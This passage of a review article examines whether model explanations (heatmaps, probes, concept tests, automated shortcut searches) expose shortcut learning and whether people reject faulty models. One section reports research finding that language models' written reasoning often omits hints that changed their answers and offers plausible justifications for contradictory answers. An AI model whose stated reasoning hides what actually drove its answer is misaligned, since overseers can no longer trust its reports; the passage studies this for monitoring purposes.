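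Atrey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. They recommend making each claim one that an experiment could disprove. The claim should state which objects are bright in the heatmap, what the network has supposedly learned and how it should therefore behave. Lapuschkin and colleagues' tests of the horse tag and the sky-coloured borders would meet this standard.

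### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

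*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explanations has a more serious version of the same problem. Earlier researchers had found convincing explanations of untrained networks with almost every kind of method, including heatmaps, searches for the parts of a network that perform a task, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can label. An untrained network has learned nothing, so it had no learned features or mechanisms for these methods to find.

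The paper's own experiments use probes. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a fact, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a network's internal numbers. Researchers often take a successful probe as evidence that the network has worked out that fact. The suggested remedy is to run the same analysis on many scrambled copies of the network. If T is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and T₁ to T_B are its accuracies on B scrambled copies, then

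p = (1 + number of copies with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and at least as accurate on 12 of 100 scrambled copies. The p-value is then 13/101, or about 0.13, which is weak evidence that training made a difference. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Probes on every layer of BERT, a widely used language network, told positive film reviews from negative ones much more accurately than guessing would. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 scrambled versions of BERT. A scrambled network still turns different words into different numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers go with praise. When probes were used to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the scrambled networks.

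Pythia, the trained network, passed one of these tests. Probes for the location of named places explained about 45% of the variation using only the network's initial representation of each word. Scrambled layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between the two was far too large to be chance. So the comparison can also separate what a network computes from what was already in its input.

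This matters when someone searches for shortcuts. An X-ray model may not use the hospital's tag even if a probe can read the tag from the model's internal numbers. A probe could probably find traces of the tag in a scrambled model too.

The paper calls its comparison with scrambled networks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all pass. In its example, a network has two internal units, A and B, that both copy the input (0 or 1), and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who switches off B finds that the network works as before and concludes that A produces the output. Someone who switches off A concludes the same about B. The two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them. However, forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which contradicts the explanation that mentions only B. Large networks often have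 such duplicate routes, and nobody knows beforehand which changes will reveal them.

The proposal is therefore to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states which questions q the explanation should answer (for example, "What happens to the output if A is 1?"), which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. An explanation e then has an average error

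L(e) = E_q[D(true answer to q, answer predicted by e)],

where D is the error on one question. The researcher reports that error, how much the explanation varies between samples and settings, and any rival explanations that do equally well. For the two-unit network, an honest report based only on switching units off would say that either unit is enough.

The paper argues that most of the improvements in methods so far, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, are themselves statistical corrections. This is its answer to researchers who would say that better methods will solve these problems without new statistics. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest ideas. A developer therefore needs most of these statistics when citing a heatmap as grounds for deployment, but not when using it to decide what to test next.

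### Disagreement and agreement between methods

Someone without a planted cause or a scrambled network to test against might compare several explanation methods, but these often disagree. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites research in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed, and Carmichael and Scheirer mention a study that found practitioners have no principled way to resolve such conflicts.

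Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Gradients and integrated gradients, for example, measure different things, so one can correctly give a feature a score of zero while the other gives it a high score. But a developer who wants to know whether the model uses a tag still has to find out which method measures that. A developer who is free to choose the method can also pick the one that gives the most reassuring explanation. People can even make explanations misleading on purpose.

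Agreement is better evidence if the methods are likely to make different mistakes. Schuster and Boge propose two conditions. Each method must first be consistent by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Different methods with the same goal must then agree about the same model or prediction, and must stop agreeing when one is explaining a different case from the other. Formally, if X and X̂ are the explanations from two methods, d measures the distance between explanations, and φ converts one format into the other, they agree about case z when

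d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε,

where ε is a tolerance that depends on the purpose.

The requirement that explanations differ between cases is meant to catch methods that agree for a bad reason. For example, integrated gradients and gradient × input may both outline a bird because both multiply by the picture's pixels. They would agree just as well about a partly scrambled network, which would expose the problem.

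Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong, and they offer no new data on how often methods that meet their conditions are right. They consider consistency the only generally available way to make explanations more trustworthy, since nobody knows the correct explanation of a real model. That seems too pessimistic, because tests with planted causes can show how often a method finds a tag when there is one, even though they can't supply the correct explanation of a hospital's own model. Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence if both have passed such a test.

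### When a model explains itself in words

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Anyone can read this explanation, but nothing guarantees that its steps are the ones that determined the answer, because the model produces them in the same way as any other text.

Researchers test written reasoning in much the same ways as they test heatmaps. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), one group cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If inserting a serious mistake into a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't need that step. Other researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

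Models trained to reason at length before answering do better on such tests. *Lie to Me* describes a comparison in which three of them (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than similar models without this training. However, the researchers used only hints about what the user believed. Faithfulness also varies with the task, so a good result on one set of questions may not hold for another.

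Planted hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from ordinary influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. If a model says yes to both "Is A taller than B?" and "Is B taller than A?", and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument is probably a justification for an answer that had another cause. Reasoning models also did this, though less than other models.

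Cornish and Rogers, whose work *Lie to Me* summarizes, gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A shortcut in a test environment works like a helpful hint, because it leads to the right answer. If other models behave the same way, their written reasoning will be least likely to mention a shortcut while the shortcut still works. In some cases, the model may not have mentioned a helpful hint because it could solve the puzzle without it. To find out, a developer has to remove the hint and see whether the model still gets the answer.

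## Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Developers can use an artificial tag to check whether an explanation method detects tags, but only if someone has thought of tags. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when nobody suspects the shortcut. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for grading knee arthritis from X-rays without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag. They conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut the engineer already suspects, but can't be relied on to reveal an unsuspected one. Other researchers have since built programs that search for shortcuts without being told what to look for, with mixed results.

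### A planted tag, stripe and blur

The main experiments used X-rays of children's hands, which a model sorted into five stages of bone development. The researchers altered the training images from the "pre-puberty" stage by adding a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. They ran similar experiments on knee X-rays and on photographs of ten dog breeds.

A model trained on altered images might still ignore the alteration, so they measured how much each model depended on it. They took images without the signal that the model did not already label "pre-puberty", added the signal, and counted how often the label changed to "pre-puberty". If f(x) is the model's answer for image x, s(x) is the same image with the signal added, and j is the class that goes with the signal, the *spurious score* is

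P(f(s(x)) = j | f(x) ≠ j).

A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The score comes from changing images and observing how the model answers, so the researchers knew which models were faulty without relying on any explanation.

They then compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The "ideal" heatmap in the table marks only the tag.

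| Heatmaps compared (bone age, tag) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Known signal*: faulty model on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| *Cause for concern*: faulty and sound models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| *False alarm*: sound and faulty models on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
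| *False alarm, second version*: sound model on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A bright tag on a heatmap is weak evidence that the model relies on it, even for someone who suspected the tag beforehand. The known-signal scores suggest that heatmaps can confirm a suspected tag, but the sound models' scores in the bottom row are not much lower. With the gradient method, the faulty model's heatmaps scored 0.65 and the sound model's 0.56. On the dog photographs, the sound models' gradient heatmaps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the faulty models' (0.71). The index compares whole pictures, though, so it may understate a difference confined to a small tag.

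Guided backpropagation has the highest score in every row, including those where a high score is bad. In the earlier tests, randomizing the network's weights barely changed the method's heatmaps. Its success with the known tag may therefore depend more on the tag's sharp edges than on the model.

The cause-for-concern measure represents an inspector who doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues argue that she won't detect the shortcut from heatmaps if those of the model that relies on the tag look like those of a sound model. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the heatmaps did differ. But the inspector has no sound model to compare with. Even if she had one, she might not know what the difference meant, because two sound models trained from different random seeds can also produce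 different heatmaps.

The measure also underestimates how likely she is to see images with the tag. A test set from the same source as the training set would contain the tag too, and an inspector who looked at a few dozen heatmaps would probably come across it. She might then notice it without having suspected it, as happened with the tag on the horse photographs.

A blurred background is harder to find even for someone who knows about it. In the bone-age experiment, the known-signal scores for the blur ranged from 0.13 to 0.21, so the heatmaps looked almost nothing like the ideal one.

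### Concepts and influential training images

The study also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce heatmaps. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines by giving examples. To test for hospital tags, the user collects some images with tags and some without. A program runs them through the network and records the activity h in one of its inner layers. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and the classifier's weights form a vector v that points from "no tag" towards "tag". The sensitivity of class k's score to the concept is

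S = ∇f_k(h) · v.

A positive value means that moving the network's activity slightly towards "tag" would raise the score for that class.

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions that doctors use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers added the shortcut itself as a further concept, TCAV showed that the faulty models relied on the tag or the stripes, but it struggled with the blur. When they tested only the six medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the faulty models and the sound ones. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps, but it can only test concepts that somebody supplies.

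An extension called ACE is meant to remove this limitation by cutting images into segments and using the segments as concepts. In the researchers' test, the cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

*Influence functions* trace a prediction back to the training images that shaped it. They estimate how much the model's error on a test image xₜ would change if a training image xᵢ had counted for slightly more during training:

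I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ).

Here ℓ is the error on one image, and the gradients show how it changes with the model's weights. The rightmost term, ∇ℓ(xᵢ), gives the direction in which the training image pushes the weights. Multiplying it by H⁻¹, the inverse of the curvature H of the total training error, gives how far the weights would move. Multiplying by the first gradient then gives the change in error on the test image. H is very large for a deep network and the estimates can be inaccurate, so the researchers calculated influence on a simpler linear model that they had trained to imitate the network.

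For a tagged test image, more of the most influential training images had tags when the model was faulty than when it was sound. To discover the tag this way, a user has to pick a tagged image and notice what the influential images have in common. A common quality check could even mislead the user. It measures the share of the most influential images that belong to the same class as the test image, and this share rose when the model relied on the planted signal.

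### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. All participants saw the model's predictions with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

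| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, which is only the middle of the scale. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, participants also rated the faulty model lower than the sound one, so these explanations helped them a little to tell the two apart. Influence functions lowered both ratings equally, which suggests that they made people more cautious but no better at finding the fault.

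Among participants who were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. This fits the earlier result that TCAV can detect a visible signal once somebody names it. Participants who were warned but saw no explanation preferred the faulty model to the sound one. A warning evidently doesn't help much if people can't check the model.

Adebayo and colleagues call the explanations ineffective because none led unwarned participants to reject a faulty model. This is a reasonable standard for a hospital deciding whether to install a model, but a drop of one point might still be useful to a developer who wants to know which models to examine more closely.

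### Sorting explanations when few images break the pattern

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heatmaps to compare explanations across a whole collection of images, which none of these tests did. It revealed the padding around the aeroplane photographs, which researchers had missed when checking by hand. Explanations can therefore reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, but one success doesn't show how often this method works.

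Delzer and Bender (2026) tried SpRAy on nine datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mainly to compare methods of repairing models. Most of these methods require knowing which images contain the misleading cue. For eight of the datasets, they selected or altered 1,000 images to strengthen a particular correlation. In the versions with the strongest correlations, only 10 of the 500 images in each class broke the pattern. One model learned to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones by how opaque a watermark was. It got 94.0% right on validation images with the same correlation, but 51.3% when watermarks and smiles were evenly mixed.

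The researchers then checked whether SpRAy's groups matched the cue they had in mind. The last column shows the share of correct labels in the worst and best groups.

| Task | Misleading cue | Datasets with usable labels | Correct labels per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 2 of 2 | 82–100% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 1 of 2 | 20–99% |
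| Blond hair | Gender | 0 of 2 | – |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital's colour cast | 1 of 2 | 65–100% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 1 of 1 | 63–97% |

SpRAy worked reliably only for the simplest cue. It did poorly on the watermark, even though one of its original successes was finding a tag on horse photographs. This may be because the horse photographs either had the tag or didn't, whereas every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The images that broke the pattern may also have been too few and too different from one another to form a recognizable group.

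Even the successful searches needed a lot of human guidance. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the results as two-dimensional maps and marked the groups by hand. They tried many settings, especially different network layers as the source of the relevance scores. Inner layers can separate features that overlap in the picture, such as colour and texture. Good-looking heatmaps did not necessarily produce good groups. The researchers knew what they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't would have reached the same results.

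However, some of these failures revealed other possible shortcuts. In the tissue samples, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue. In the blond-hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender had planted neither cue and count both as distractions, but a developer looking for unsuspected shortcuts would want to know about them. The study did not test how much the models relied on either cue, so neither is confirmed as a shortcut.

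The study also describes *counterfactual explanations*, which are made by changing an image as little as possible until the model changes its answer, much like the redrawn chest X-rays in the COVID-19 research. If the mouth changes when the answer goes from "not smiling" to "smiling", the model is probably using the right feature, but if the watermark becomes more opaque instead, the model is probably using a shortcut. This method doesn't require a list of suspected shortcuts or a large group of similar images, but someone has to judge each altered image. In these experiments, a second model trained on balanced data did this instead of a person, so the results don't show whether people would notice a change they weren't expecting. A developer who already had such a model could also deploy it instead of the one being checked.

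### Programs that propose shortcuts in text

Several groups published more automated searches in 2026. For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to suggest possible shortcuts and then test whether a classifier really relies on them. Their main experiment uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The search has four stages:

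1. **Suggest rules.** A language model reads examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, such as a negative word in the second sentence. It writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. **Check the data.** A program runs the rules on the collection and keeps those that are clearly linked to a label, both in one part of the data and in a second part held back for confirmation.
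3. **Look for suspicious mistakes.** The program takes examples in which the pattern appears but its usual label is wrong. It keeps the rule if the classifier gives that label more often there than when the pattern is absent.
4. **Edit the text.** A language model removes the pattern while trying to preserve the correct answer. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls by a significant amount, the rule counts as a confirmed shortcut.

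The last stage matters because a classifier may not use every pattern in the data. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had about ten times the odds of being contradictions as other pairs, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa, the classifiers tested, relied on this pattern. Of the ten rules that passed the statistical check, the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a difference that searching the data alone would not have revealed.

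Nobody planted these shortcuts, but researchers already knew about most of them, including the tendency to answer "implies" when the sentences share many words. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa partly because earlier research had established which shortcuts each uses, so they could score their results against those findings. The language model that suggested the rules may also have been trained on text describing MNLI's flaws. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method can confirm known shortcuts than that it can discover new ones.

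A second experiment used online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Without seeing any demographic labels, the program found rules that covered six of the eight identity groups recorded in the collection. By contrast, the ten single words most strongly linked to toxicity were all insults and covered none of the groups. The edits confirmed all ten of the program's rules for both classifiers, although one rule failed a stricter test on BERT that removed only one pattern at a time.

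On film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 rules that Ravuru and Srivastava could test. They see this as a success, because words such as "terrible" express what the task is supposed to measure. But the result is less informative than it sounds, because each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment. Other words could still convey that sentiment, so a classifier could depend heavily on sentiment words in general without depending on any one pattern.

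Removing a pattern can also change other things about the text, although the correct label stayed the same in 94 of the 100 edits checked. When several patterns appeared together, the standard test removed them all at once, so the measured effect may overstate what each contributes. The search can't find a shortcut based on topic or writing style unless someone can express it as a short rule.

### From sounds to captions

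*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) summarizes explanations in words. It builds on *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the idea behind LIME to sound. A program silences random stretches of a recording, logs the classifier's outputs, and trains a random forest to predict those outputs from which parts were silent. The forest then indicates which tenths of a second mattered most. In a test with a classifier that detects the word "little", the explanations located the word almost perfectly.

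The new method keeps roughly the most important tenth of each recording and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings from each class and lists up to five sounds that recur in that class but not in the others. A sound stays on the list if the text model identifies it from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

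To test this, the researchers chose recordings in which two sounds naturally occur together, such as applause and laughter. The sounds were real, but this selection created the strong correlation between them. The researchers then measured how much worse each classifier did on recordings without the second sound. Four of the five had learned the shortcut.

| Sound to recognize | Accompanying sound | Shortcut learned? | Relevant description |
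|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | Yes | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | Yes | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | Yes | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | Yes | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | No | None |

The method clearly named three of the four shortcuts. "Continuous sound" is vague, but it could prompt someone to listen to the recordings.

The researchers report no false alarms, meaning that the method didn't name the planted sound when a classifier hadn't learned to use it. Someone who didn't know the planted sound would still have to sort through other odd descriptions. The lists for dogs included "sneezing", apparently because an audio model misheard a small dog, and those for applause included "explosion" and "beep". "Crowd noise" also appeared for applause, and 21 of the 30 recordings contained crowds. Crowd noise could be a real shortcut that nobody planted. To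 find out, a user would have to remove it and see whether the classifier still recognized the applause.

### Searching image models

For images, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, group explanations by where a shortcut appears. They compare heatmaps from three models: the one under examination, one trained to recognize a suspected attribute such as the patient's sex, and one trained for the original task on balanced data. If u, v and w are the three heatmaps of the same image, the shortcut score is

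corr(u − û, v − v̂),

where û and v̂ are the parts of u and v that a linear model can predict from w. A high score means that the examined model and the attribute model emphasize the same places for reasons that the balanced model doesn't share. The program maps the regions responsible for this agreement and sorts the maps into recurring patterns.

The researchers deliberately created correlations in five datasets. In one, 90% of the training X-rays showing fluid around the lungs came from women, and 90% of those without it came from men. The shortcut maps often highlighted the shadow of the breasts or areas below the lungs. Across the five datasets, the patterns also helped identify images that the model was likely to get wrong.

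Tests that covered parts of the images gave less clear results. Covering the regions that the method linked to the real task usually harmed accuracy more than covering random ones, as it should. But covering the shortcut regions did not consistently reduce the difference in accuracy between groups, and sometimes increased it, possibly because a shortcut such as a watery background is so large that covering an eighth of the picture leaves much of the shortcut visible. In any case, the method can't reveal an attribute that nobody suspects, because someone has to name and label the attribute before training the second model.

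Other methods can search for shortcuts without being told which ones to look for. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces links between concepts inside an image network and flags concepts that the network uses to recognise a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. It found that a network trained on ImageNet associated graffiti with freight cars and bird feeders with hummingbirds. Nobody had planted these associations, but earlier researchers had already found them. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only a classifier's output probabilities. It repeatedly rewrites an image generator's prompt to get pictures that the classifier confidently assigns to a given class, then collects the words that worked. Its evidence of unintended cues consists of selected examples, which show that the method can find some of these cues but not how many it misses.

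Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, examine models that search for images matching a piece of text. Such a model has no single correct ranking for a query like "good person", so an auditor can't look for groups on which its accuracy drops. Their program instead captions every image, extracts the things mentioned and compares how often each appears among the top results and in the whole collection:

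Δ(e) = (share of top results that mention e) − (share of all images that mention e).

On a collection of faces, one model returned disproportionately many smiling people for the query "good". For the query "person", the share of Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher in its top results than in the whole collection. When the researchers repeated the "person" search on a second collection, 14 of the 15 associations they could compare, across several models, pointed in the same direction. The method also recovered planted correlations, such as one involving greyscale images. But the researchers didn't edit the faces, so a model that favours smiling people might be responding to something else those photographs share.

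The captions will contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that these need not reverse the result. Suppose the captioning model mentions a smile in a fraction α of the images that have one and a fraction β of those that don't. The expected measured difference is then (α − β) times the true difference. For example, if α is 0.8 and β is 0.1, a true rise from 30% to 50% appears as a rise from 31% to 45%. This assumes that the captioning model makes mistakes at the same rates in the top results as in the rest of the collection. The captioning model also has to mention the feature at least sometimes. If it never mentioned blurred backgrounds, α and β would both be zero, and the measured difference would be zero however strongly the search model favoured blurred images.

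## Do people who see explanations turn down bad models?

A faithful explanation that highlights a shortcut helps only if its reader notices the problem and acts on it. A developer might choose the better of two models, a hospital might reject a model before installing it, and a doctor might overrule one prediction from a model already in use. In experiments, explanations have helped people choose between models. They have also lowered people's opinions of faulty models, though often not enough for people to clearly reject them, and have done little to help people overrule wrong predictions.

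Evidence about one of these decisions may not apply to another. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) treats selecting a model, validating it and working alongside it as separate uses of explanations that need separate experiments. Someone can pick the better of two bad models without knowing how good a model needs to be, but they need some idea of that to reject one. A doctor who notices that an X-ray model relied on the hospital's tag still doesn't know whether to overrule the model, because the tag may well point to the right diagnosis for this patient.

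The evidence on choosing between models comes mainly from the 2016 experiment in which most crowd workers picked the better of two newsgroup classifiers using LIME explanations. Later experiments have mostly tested the other two decisions.

### Rejecting a model before deployment

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs of dogs, the breeds a model had predicted, and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives some of the median ratings.

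| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on a spurious correlation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants said that the heatmaps for the model with the spurious correlation didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, but ratings of the model still varied widely, and some people recommended it. Participants were more firmly against recommending the model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. When a shortcut works on the test images, the predictions don't reveal it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

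In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), data scientists also missed most of the planted faults. The researchers watched 11 of them, all from one large technology company, examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP. Others used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a person can view each one as a curve.

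The researchers had tampered with the data. For 10% of the high earners, for example, they replaced the age with 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed. One participant saw the spike and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that three of the job categories were different names for federal employees. On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion.

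Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real explanations, but they rated it just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, only 18.3% gave it a low rating for readiness and 14.2% were neutral. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the scores in an explanation of a single prediction. The survey shows that people misread explanation tools, but everyone in it had one, so it doesn't show whether they would have judged the model better without them.

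*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes an experiment that did vary how much information people received. The researchers built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. The researchers asked 83 lay people to judge eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw each candidate's details, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. Another also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

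All the added information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. People who saw all of it agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing, but 12 of the 28 people who saw the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender. The groups that saw more mentioned such problems less often.

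Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the feature-importance scores that would have exposed the model, so their result is a warning about irrelevant detail. People might be better at rejecting bad models when the explanation shows what the model depends on. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) supports this. In its experiments on biased models, people trusted a model less when the explanation gave more explicit information, apparently because those who understood it better were more likely to notice its bias.

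Uninformative heatmaps can do harm too. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which 1,150 people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Some saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the classifier. They predicted its decisions less well than people who saw no explanation.

### Overruling a prediction in use

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether such a review protects patients. They randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's predictions with or without heatmaps. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure,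 looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from reasonably accurate models and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

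| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for this improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the loss, but even the top of the range is well short of a full recovery.

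University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of these heatmaps, which clearly highlighted bone instead of lung because bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who didn't have it. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to communicate.

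Clinicians in the study did not judge whether a hospital should install the biased models. A clinician who saw only three predictions from these models, along with three from better models, had little chance to notice a pattern. A committee that looked at 50 such heatmaps from one biased model might have rejected it for using bone, even if no member could tell which patients it had got wrong.

Heatmaps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this study among the more reliable.

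An explanation can improve people's average performance without helping them recognize mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in words raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that explanations raise the share of good decisions whenever the AI is right more than about a third of the time, because people follow it more. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

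AI systems that check answers can have the same weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge whether an answer is correct. On average, plausible explanations made the models less likely to reject wrong answers and, by a similar amount, correct ones, with no clear change in their ability to tell the two apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, as their standards for accepting an answer hardly changed. Replacing human readers with an AI judge therefore doesn't guarantee better recognition of wrong answers, although the choice of judge matters.

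### When people can see the whole model

The explanation methods could have caused some of these failures, since heatmaps can be unfaithful and hard to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided that problem by showing people the model itself. In four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula. The shortest version started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula.

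People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But they were no more inclined to follow the model's predictions on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it didn't account for how odd this combination was. People who saw the model's formula corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction, even though they could in principle have spotted the problem from the formula. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

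Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment's details. To test this, they told some participants in a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The message led people to correct the price more, and among those who saw it, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The result shows that people can understand a model and still miss its mistakes, but the participants were lay people looking at one kind of model, so it may not hold for specialists.

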